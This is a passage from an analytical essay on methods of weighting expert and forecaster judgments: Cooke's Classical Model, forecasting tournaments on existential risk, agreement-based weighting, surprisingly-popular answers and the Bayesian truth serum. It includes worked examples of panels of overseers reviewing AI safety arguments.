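In 2013 Cooke had advised using fewer than half of the seeds to set the weights and keeping at least eight for the test. For a panel with ten seeds, that meant setting the weights on one or two, and in the corresponding rows performance weighting won 22 and 19 times. Nineteen wins out of 33 could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke preferred the 80% split because weights from so few seeds are erratic and very different from those a real panel would use. This is a good reason, but the usually quoted number of wins comes from one of the most favorable splits.

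### What a two-question test can detect

With ten seed questions, an 80% split leaves only two for the test. Two questions can hardly reveal overconfidence, as the average statistical accuracy of three hypothetical pools shows. The figures for five and ten questions come from Cooke's simulations, and those for two follow from the same formula.

| Test questions | 90% ranges catch 90% of true values | Ranges catch 80% | Ranges catch 60% |
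|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Suppose the perfectly calibrated pool has an informativeness of 1 and the badly overconfident pool in the last column has an informativeness of 2. The overconfident pool then has the higher product on a two-question test (0.66 against 0.56) but the lower one on a ten-question test (0.26 against 0.44). A short test therefore favors the pool with narrower ranges, which is usually the performance-weighted one. These figures suggest that the ratio between the two pools' scores depends on the length of the test, although Colson and Cooke treat it as unaffected.

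A test with few questions can also miss a real advantage. In the Great Lakes panel, the equal-weight pool was badly calibrated, and the performance-weighted pool scored about 14 times as high on the full set of 13 seed questions. When Colson and Cooke used 10% of the seed questions to set the weights and tested them on the rest, the performance-weighted pool still scored 2.18 times as high. When they used 80% to set the weights, the ratio was 1.02, partly because too few questions were left to show the equal-weight pool's poor calibration.

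Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi repeated the 80% test on their 49 panels, which include most or all of the earlier 33. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of them, but its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, so its whole advantage came from informativeness. They describe the loss of accuracy as modest. But on a two-question test, 0.54 is almost what a perfectly calibrated pool would get, while a pool might get 0.43 if its 90% ranges caught only about three quarters of the true values. This comparison is rough, because the actual tests varied in length and a pool can also lose accuracy by guessing consistently too high or too low.

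The value of the trade depends on the decision. Doubling a pool's informativeness roughly halves the width of its 90% ranges, which is very useful to someone choosing between similar options. Someone deciding how high to build a dike, or whether an AI system is too dangerous to release, has more to lose from a range that leaves out the worst case.

The size of the gain depended mainly on whether the panel included a good expert. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, performance weighting scored on average 2.1 times as high as equal weighting, and otherwise only 1.2 times. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made little difference. Most panels had at least one good expert, although about three quarters of the 530 experts had statistical accuracy below 0.05.

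Even a method that usually works may pick the wrong people for a particular panel. For the 2018 ice-sheet study, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible group of 13 of the 16 seed questions, which gave 560 sets of weights. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one set. Seven of those eight each received all the weight in some sets and none in others. As Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, the test supports the general method but not the particular pool that a study uses.

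Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of the favorable analyses, and Mazzuchi, one of Eggstaff's co-authors, later worked with him. The two analyses from outside this group, Clemen's and Lin and Cheng's, found the least benefit from performance weighting. But both used the biased one-at-a-time method, so the difference doesn't prove that the developers judged performance weighting too generously. A test by outsiders, with longer sets of held-out questions and a split chosen in advance, would be more convincing than another favorable result on the 80% index.

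It would also help to compare performance weighting with equally small groups of experts chosen at random. Performance weighting usually relies on one expert or a few, and pooling a few experts' estimates tends to give narrower ranges than pooling everyone's, whoever those few are. The published counts of wins compare it with the whole panel instead, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right experts and how much comes from choosing fewer.

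### Best estimates

Many people who consult experts want only a single number. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one for each seed question. The simplest was to average the experts' medians. The other two averaged the experts' whole distributions, with either equal or performance weights, and took the median of the result.

These methods can give very different answers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. The medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

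Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the equal-weight distribution and 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted distribution. Performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, even with the advantage of being scored on the same seed questions used to set them. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, which an organiser can do without seed questions.

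Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is even worse. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert considers likely. In 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, pools built this way had statistical accuracy below 0.05.

### Are some experts really better?

Differences between experts on ten questions might be due to chance. One expert may have been tired, or the seed questions may have happened to suit another. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers within each panel to test what they call the "random expert hypothesis", the view that such accidents explain all the differences.

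A panel of 15 experts might answer ten seed questions. For each question separately, a computer randomly assigns the 15 answers among 15 imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert ends up with a mixture of real people's answers. The computer then scores the imaginary panel in the usual way and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the real experts differ only by chance, the real panel's scores should resemble those of a typical shuffled panel.

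Chance usually didn't explain the differences between experts. One measure was the panel's average statistical accuracy. Shuffling answers among the experts turns a mixture of good and bad experts into a group of mediocre ones, and because the score drops steeply as performance worsens, mediocre experts mostly score close to zero. By chance, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Seven other measures, such as the best score on the panel and the spread of scores, gave similarly strong results. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance may still be an adequate explanation in about a fifth of the panels.

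This is good evidence that experts perform consistently across the seeds in a panel, and it avoids the problem of tiny test sets. But consistency doesn't always come from skill, because when the seeds share a cause, as the Dutch rents did, an analyst can do well on all of them with one lucky guess about that cause. Shuffling breaks up that run of successes, so the lucky guess looks like a lasting difference in ability.

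Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis counts against equal weights, because the hypothesis would have to be true if equal weights were at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because equal weights can still do better when people really do differ in ability, as the research on combining forecasts shows.

They recognise that their results on the seed questions might not extend to the target questions if the differences came from something peculiar to the seeds. Shuffling the seeds can't rule this out, because the test uses only answers to seeds.

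### The dispute with Bolger and Rowe

Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that unequal weights are unlikely to bring any significant benefit. They doubt that anyone can build a reliable and valid measure of what an expert knows about a subject, and without one the weights have no sensible basis. They criticize mainly the Classical Model but extend the argument to any scheme that imposes unequal weights from outside.

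Cooke replied to Bolger and Rowe under the same title, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objecting that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. They answered with *There is Data, and then there is Data*, stating in its subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle the matter.

Their complaint has two parts, reliability and validity, which need different evidence. The shuffling test supports Cooke on reliability for most panels, although the ice-sheet study shows how erratic the weights on a single panel can be. Validity depends on whether performance on the seed questions carries over to the target questions. The public data contain much less evidence about that, and the option traders show that people can score well for stating uncertainty without any special knowledge of what will happen next. Cooke could fairly answer that his method is meant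 to find people who state uncertainty well, which is often what a risk analyst needs. That answer is weaker when the task is to find the flaw in an argument.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried performance weighting in ecology, where it was still rare. They applied the weights to experts' answers to 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The experts had given, discussed and revised these answers under the IDEA protocol. The study found that the weights could improve the pooled judgments, but with no guarantee in advance that they would. Hemming and colleagues see validation as the main benefit of seed questions, because an organiser can check which way of combining the judgments best represents the uncertainty, even if that turns out to be equal weights.

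Cooke and Goossens likewise see no scientific objection to a client's preference for equal weights, as long as the equal-weight pool is acceptably calibrated. An organiser needs seeds to check this, and a full study with seeds typically takes one person one to three months. Such a study showed that the equal-weight pool's ranges could not be trusted for the nuclear panels on deposition, though it would have shown that equal weights were good enough for many other panels.

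## Forecasting tournaments: from short-run to long-run questions

The typical expert panel had ten or twenty seed questions, whereas forecasting tournaments have hundreds. With so few seeds, analysts often had only a handful left to test a panel's weights on. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a four-year competition between five university teams to predict world events. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the questions were ones intelligence analysts routinely face, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. Most had an answer within a year.

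Organisers of a forecasting tournament can rank people on one year's questions and see how the same people do on the next year's. This is a strong test of whether skill lasts, but a weak test of whether it transfers to different kinds of questions, because the second year's questions are much like the first year's.

### The Brier score

IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores, a measure from weather forecasting. For a yes-or-no question,

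Brier score = 2(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way, and the worst possible score is 2.

The Brier score is strictly proper on every question, so it needs no cut-off to encourage honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.42 from saying so and 0.60 from claiming to be certain, where lower is better. Unlike the Classical Model's statistical accuracy, the Brier score also rewards knowing which events will happen. If 60% of a set of events occur, a forecaster who says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.48, barely better than the 0.50 from always saying "50%".

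A plain average of Brier scores can mislead when people choose which questions to answer and when. An election, for example, is easier to predict the day before than three months before. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a common correction. The analyst averages a person's score over the days a question was open, subtracts the average score of everyone who answered it, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores.

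### Superforecasters

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. Afterwards the researchers called the most accurate 2% of their volunteers "superforecasters". AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the researchers put these people in teams together the following year.

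*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept their high accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. This rules out luck as the main explanation for their accuracy. In a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variation in one season's scores came from luck, the same people should average only about 1.2 the next season, and if all of it did, they should fall back to the mean.

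The superforecasters' continued lead doesn't show how much selection contributed, because the best forecasters from one year also got better working conditions the next, including better teammates. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute the project's success partly to its elite teams, but also to training, incentives for rigorous thinking and better ways of combining forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) links accuracy to traits people bring with them, such as cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, but also to training, teamwork, time spent on each forecast and how often people revised their forecasts.

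### The IDEA groups

A smaller project in the same tournament kept conditions more equal. Its forecasters followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each person studied a question alone and gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The group then saw everyone's estimates and discussed them. Afterward, each member privately gave a second set, and the researchers averaged the best estimates.

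Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe the results in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions. Nobody answered more than 96, and only eight people took part every year. From the third year, the researchers put the people with the best average Brier scores from the previous year into a "Super-group". It was the same size as the other groups, typically about ten people, and its members did not know it was special.

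The Super-group was more accurate than the other groups in each year that had one, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with lasting skill, but it is much weaker evidence for it than the superforecasters' record. Groups are also harder to tell apart than individuals because averaging cancels out much of each person's error, even in a mediocre group.

In 2013–14, Hanea and colleagues also calculated Classical Model weights for the Super-group's members, using the version for yes-or-no events. The weights improved the group's score slightly, but this gain was not significant either, and they measured it on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Weighting probably had little to add, since everyone in the group had already qualified by forecasting well.

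Among the 53 people who had answered at least 20 questions, those who showed more confidence by giving narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate, so confidence was a poor substitute for a track record. Those who posted more comments and shared more sources were reliably more accurate, although this may be because good forecasters enjoyed the discussions more.

### How many questions it takes

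IARPA's next tournament let researchers measure how quickly a record becomes useful. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied 326 volunteers who forecast on 188 questions in 2018 and 547 paid workers who forecast on 398 questions in 2019. Both groups also took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

For the 2018 season, the researchers estimated each person's skill from the first 10 questions to resolve, then the first 20, and so on up to 80. They used each estimate, together with the test results, age, gender, education and how active the person had been, to predict accuracy on the remaining 108 questions. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance, which included how active people were, predicted accuracy better than the tests did. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy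 better than past accuracy did when fewer than 40 questions had resolved. Among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a session, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

The scoring method also mattered. The table shows how much of the variation in later accuracy between forecasters each version of the model explained.

| Season | Resolved questions | Simple scores | Adjusted for timing | Item response theory |
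|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, volunteers | 80 | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| 2019, paid workers | 200 | 41% | 48% | 53% |

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. An organiser with few seed questions could use it to learn more from each, but only if enough people have answered them to show which ones separate forecasters well.

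These counts include only questions that had resolved, and most people had answered only some of them. The 2018 volunteers answered an average of 14 of the 188 questions, so even a short personal record can be informative when scores allow for difficulty and timing. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a small study of public health staff in England, found almost no correlation between scores in a first and a second tournament. But only nine people took part in both, and with a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

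Better estimates of skill improved the crowd's forecasts surprisingly little. Himmelstein and colleagues weighted people by their rank in predicted skill and tested the weighted crowds on 64 later questions from 2018. Every weighted crowd beat the unweighted one, by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations. Weights that used past accuracy were at most slightly better than weights based on the tests alone. In 2019, past accuracy added more, but how the researchers had measured it made no significant difference.

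The same study included something close to a set of Cooke's seed questions. Forecasters took a true-or-false quiz on current affairs and said how confident they were in each answer, which gave everyone who finished the quiz an overconfidence score. The quiz predicted forecasting accuracy inconsistently, though organisers would like to rely on this sort of test because the answers are available at once. Its reliability was poor, at 0.44 for the 50-question version and zero for the 15-question version, so the result is more evidence of the problem with badly made seed questions than evidence against Cooke's method.

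Himmelstein led the development of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which may be a better test. It takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort more than 40 signs of forecasting skill into five categories. Past accuracy has the strongest link with accuracy, and signs based on expertise, such as degrees and publications, have roughly the weakest.

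### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

All of these studies tested people on questions that resolved within about a year, and the method for finding superforecasters depends on such questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* called for a new generation of tournaments that address threats to humanity's survival while still holding people accountable for short-term accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament of this kind from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100, and had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

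The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for the end of the century.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. A single estimate of extinction risk can therefore vary sixfold depending on whom one trusts. Performance weighting would give more weight to whoever did better on the short-run questions.

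By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups had been almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

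| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

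In both fields the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts, so their forecasts were less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Which group looks more skilled therefore depends on the mix of questions. An organiser who had used only AI benchmarks as seed questions would have given the experts more weight on all other questions too.

### Forecasts that assume little will change

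Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

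This makes the scores hard to interpret as evidence of skill. A person who always expects little to change can score well on such questions without knowing anything about the subject, and the same habit would produce low estimates of extinction risk. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants did know something. But the questions couldn't show whether they knew more than someone extrapolating from last year's figures.

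ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of AI models and people, had a related problem in 2026. In July the institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price with them. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had scored worse than that price, and that none had beaten it once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Someone who copied the price would have had an excellent record. An evaluator can remove this advantage by comparing each person's score with the score for copying the price or assuming no change, much as measuring discrimination removes the advantage of overseers who accept everything.

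### What a correlation near zero means

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was significant. As a group, the most accurate quarter of participants did not rate the risks clearly higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did.

The result shows what accurate forecasters believe about long-run risks, but not whether they are right. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%. Two forecasters with good short-run records say 4% and 6%, and two with poor records say 0% and 10%. Short-run accuracy is uncorrelated with the size of the estimates, yet the forecasters with good records are closer to the true risk. If the two pairs swapped estimates, the correlation would still be zero, but the forecasters with good records would be further from the true risk. A correlation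 of zero is therefore compatible with strong transfer, no transfer or even negative transfer.

In both versions of the example, the average is 5% whether the organiser weights everyone equally or counts only the pair with better records. Similarly, weighting the tournament's participants by short-run accuracy would probably not have moved the panel clearly towards either the worried or the unworried. The superforecasters' record is therefore not enough reason to prefer 1% to 6%.

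No one will know whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy until long-run questions resolve. The question about extinction will hardly help. If humanity survives until 2100, forecasts of 1% and 6% will score 0.0002 and 0.0072, a tiny difference on a single question. If it doesn't, no one will be left to calculate the scores. The evidence will have to come from other long-run questions that have many outcomes people can live to see.

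### Why a link might not show

Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and several shared a cause. A forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all three language benchmarks, so those three provide less evidence than three independent questions would. Even if the calculation included all 169 people, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about ±0.15, and luck in the short-run scores would make any true relationship look weaker.

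The participants were also unusually alike in skill. Superforecasters had earned their place by being accurate, and the experts turned out to be about as good. Statisticians call this range restriction. If two traits have a correlation of r in a wide population, and a selected group has only a fraction u of the population's spread in the first trait, the correlation within the group is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

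A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 in a group with half the usual spread in skill. Forecasting skill could therefore be linked to views on long-run risk among people in general, yet the link could barely show among these participants. The wider link would be of little help to an organiser who hires only people who have passed a demanding test and then wants to weight them by their records, because those weights depend on the link within that narrow range of skill.

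Selection may also have affected the two groups differently. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about such risks is common in that movement.

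Another explanation concerns the questions more than the people. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two camps that make the same short-run predictions will earn the same records whatever happens, so seed questions can help to decide between them only if the camps answer those questions differently.

A survey on AI progress in 2025 produced a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. That half's predictions for five benchmarks of skills useful in AI research scored −0.014 on average, while predictions by people who expected this later scored 0.059. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39), and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

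Here the two camps did make different predictions, as people with earlier dates generally expected higher benchmark scores. The median forecast was close to the outcome on most benchmarks, so neither camp gained much advantage. Epoch AI also notes that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about the future, because some think high scores bring human-level AI closer and others think the scores mean little. A benchmark result can't settle that disagreement. Questions about AI's effects in the world bear on it more directly, and the forecasters did worse on those. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenues of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

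How well people judged their own uncertainty also varied by subject. Some gave ranges that they believed had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On four of the five benchmarks, between 76% and 87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Everyone answered the same question about revenue, so one unexpected boom could account for that shortfall.

### The questions still open

The institute is now collecting more forecasts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys scientists, industry leaders, superforecasters and others every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round that asked how much AI will speed up AI development. Some experts expect this speed-up to cause an explosion in AI capabilities, so the question is much closer to the real disagreement than a question about a benchmark score. *Experts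 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers another round, which repeated a question from the panel's first round in summer 2025 and asked about near-term progress on a benchmark that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. As such questions resolve, panel members will build track records specifically on AI.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. The institute can then compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over eight, and it plans a further comparison with questions that resolve in 2050. One 2030 question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Those forecasts will score 1.96 and 1.66 if the answer is yes, and 0.0002 and 0.016 if it is no. Either way, many more questions like this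 one will be needed to show which group deserves more weight.

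## Weights without an answer key

An organiser who can't wait years for the correct answers can look for other signs of who judges well. Some, such as a person's reputation, are visible before anyone answers a question. Others come from people's answers to the target questions, mainly from how each person's answers compare with everyone else's.

### Reputation and confidence

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested reputation as a guide to performance among 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. At six workshops, the experts privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and one another to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed them and answered again.

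The experts largely agreed about who was best. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even at workshops where most participants knew one another only from a one-minute introduction. The ratings followed years of experience fairly closely but predicted accuracy poorly. After the discussion, their correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.47 in the expected direction to 0.12 in the wrong one, and none of the results was statistically significant.

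These tests were too short to show that reputation is worthless. Averaged over the six workshops, the correlation between reputation and accuracy is a little under 0.2 in the expected direction, with a margin of error of about 0.2. With so few questions, chance would make any real correlation look weaker. But even a correlation of 0.4 would leave most of the differences in accuracy between experts unexplained. Burgman and colleagues conclude that organisers must test experts to find the accurate ones. Weighting by reputation assumes that people become respected by being right, which is doubtful in a field where nobody finds out who was right.

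Asking people how good they are works no better. Among 404 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.00 between accuracy and self-rated expertise. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people on paper and took the answer of whoever was more confident in theirs. This worked well when most people were right, but when most were wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair. Koriat's explanation is that confidence depends on how widely others share an answer, not on whether it is correct.

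### Reasons, engagement and changes of mind

In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared 21 ways of combining probabilities on up to three datasets. In the richest dataset, participants judged whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when someone repeated the study. Other teams had already repeated these studies, so the researchers knew the answers. Some of the methods weighted people by how they worked, giving more weight to those who offered more distinct reasons, wrote longer comments or changed their estimates more after discussion. These methods assume that care and openness lead to fewer errors.

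Most methods beat a simple average, but not by much. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.11 and 0.15 on the replication questions. On two sets of forecasts from the IARPA tournament, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.01 on one and 0.02 on the other. People who gave more reasons were more accurate individually, yet weighting by reasons produced some of the poorer Brier scores. Weighting by changes of mind came first on one measure of accuracy and near the bottom on others. Hanea and colleagues say it isn't clear that such weights are worthwhile.

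The most consistent method averaged everyone's probabilities with equal weight and then pushed the average away from 0.5. On the replication questions, this turned an average of 0.60 into 0.77. The researchers used the known outcomes to decide how far to push, so the method relied on an answer key. It also makes the pooled judgment worse whenever the average is on the wrong side of 0.5.

Behaviour over many questions can be more informative. The Good Judgment Project's more accurate forecasters revised often, and Atanasov and Himmelstein found that they also moved in small steps. The average size of a person's revisions correlated at 0.45 with their errors on other questions. This seems to conflict with rewarding big changes of mind, although following the news for three months is different from reconsidering an answer once after a discussion.

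Diligent overseers can still share a mistake they learned from the same textbook. Behavioural weights are also easy to game, since anyone who knows that people who write long comments get more weight can write longer ones.

### Agreement with the rest of the panel

A chair can rank reviewers by how often they agree with the chair, provided the chair does better than chance. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, in effect make every member of the panel a chair. They measure how often a person's yes-or-no verdicts match each other member's, then take the average. If people err independently, the expected difference in average agreement between members j and i is

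(pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1),

where pⱼ and pᵢ are their accuracies, N is the size of the panel and p̄ is the average accuracy of everyone else. On a panel of ten, suppose j is right 90% of the time, i 60% and the others 70%. Then j's average agreement is about 11 percentage points higher than i's. If the others are right only 30% of the time, it is 11 points lower.

The method did well on four sets of real judgments.

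| Judges | Cases | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 world events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 pairs of cities (which is larger?) | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 verdicts per person were enough to identify people who then did better than average on other cases. Good judges gave similar verdicts, while poor judges erred in many different ways. But the link between agreement and accuracy disappeared on cases that most people got wrong. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't find the people who can solve those cases, who may be the ones an organiser most needs.

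### When 70% make the same mistake

Suppose ten overseers review safety arguments, and a fifth of the arguments contain a subtle statistical flaw. Seven overseers never notice the flaw and accept these arguments, while the other three always notice it and reject them. On the remaining arguments, each overseer is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
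|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary arguments | 85% | 85% |
| Right on arguments with the subtle flaw | 0% | 100% |
| Right overall | 68% | 88% |
| Average agreement with the other nine | 73% | 64% |

Ranking by agreement puts the seven above the three, although the three are far more accurate. The panel as a whole is right 74% of the time, but the ranking fails because the formula also requires independent errors, and the panel's errors aren't independent. Kurvers and colleagues note that such patterns are possible but found no sign of them in their data.

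If the organiser weights people by agreement on the flawed arguments alone, the seven's share of the weight rises from 70% to 87.5%. Methods that repeatedly estimate the answers and the weights from each other, such as the Dawid–Skene model, can increase it further.

Seed questions can correct this. If there are enough seeds and they contain the same mix of arguments, the three will score about 88% and the seven about 68%. Log-odds weighting then gives the three a combined weight of 5.98 and the seven 5.28, so the panel rejects the flawed arguments. But if no seed contains the flaw, all ten score about 85% and the flawed arguments pass by seven votes to three. The answer key also has to come from a source other than the majority's opinion, such as flaws the organiser planted.

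### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can select a minority's answer over the majority's without an answer key. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know these two figures and initially think both possibilities equally likely. Each person's own answer then serves as a clue:

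- Someone who leans towards yes puts the chance that it is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% yes.
- Someone who leans towards no puts it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and so predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% yes.

Since 60% actually say yes, the average prediction for "yes" is about 73%. "No" gets 40% of the answers, more than the predicted 27%, so the method chooses "no".

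Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The art questions show how a shared assumption can bias a vote. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and each of them allows for this, so the vote counts the same knowledge many times. When a work was priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The new method put a work above $30,000 when only about a quarter of the professionals did.

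Whether the method would help the ten overseers depends on what they predict. Suppose the seven who accept a flawed argument expect 90% of the panel to accept it. If the three who reject it know that the flaw is easy to miss and expect 60% to accept, the average prediction is 81%. Only 70% accept, so rejection is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. If the three think the flaw is obvious and expect 10% to accept, the average prediction is 66%, which is below the actual 70%, so the method selects acceptance. The method therefore needs the minority to know that most of the panel disagrees with them. It cannot catch a flaw that everyone misses, and Prelec and colleagues claim only that it selects the answer that best fits the evidence people have.

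The theory also assumes that people know how the vote would split if each answer were true. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) points out that if they do know this, asking them for those figures directly would be easier.

### The Bayesian truth serum

People could manipulate this method by deliberately predicting little support for the answer they want to win. Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, discourages this by paying people for accurate predictions. It also pays them for giving answers that turn out to be surprisingly common, with a score of

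ln(actual share / predicted share).

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half of the respondents choose. If they predicted, on average, that 25% would choose it, the answer scores ln 2 = 0.69. If they predicted 75%, it scores −0.41. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate its support. Their honest answer therefore has the highest expected score, as long as everyone else is honest too.

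An organiser could use these scores as weights, but honest people can still be wrong. In the example, if the three who reject the flawed argument expect 60% acceptance, they earn 0.46 and the seven who accept it earn −0.15. If the three expect 10% acceptance, the seven score higher.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the truth serum needs a large group and works only for questions with a fixed set of answers. The theory also requires people to start from shared assumptions, but their assumptions are often very different. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train language models, the reward for honesty shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two overseers could easily reject the same argument because of unrelated flaws.

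### Predicting another group's forecasts

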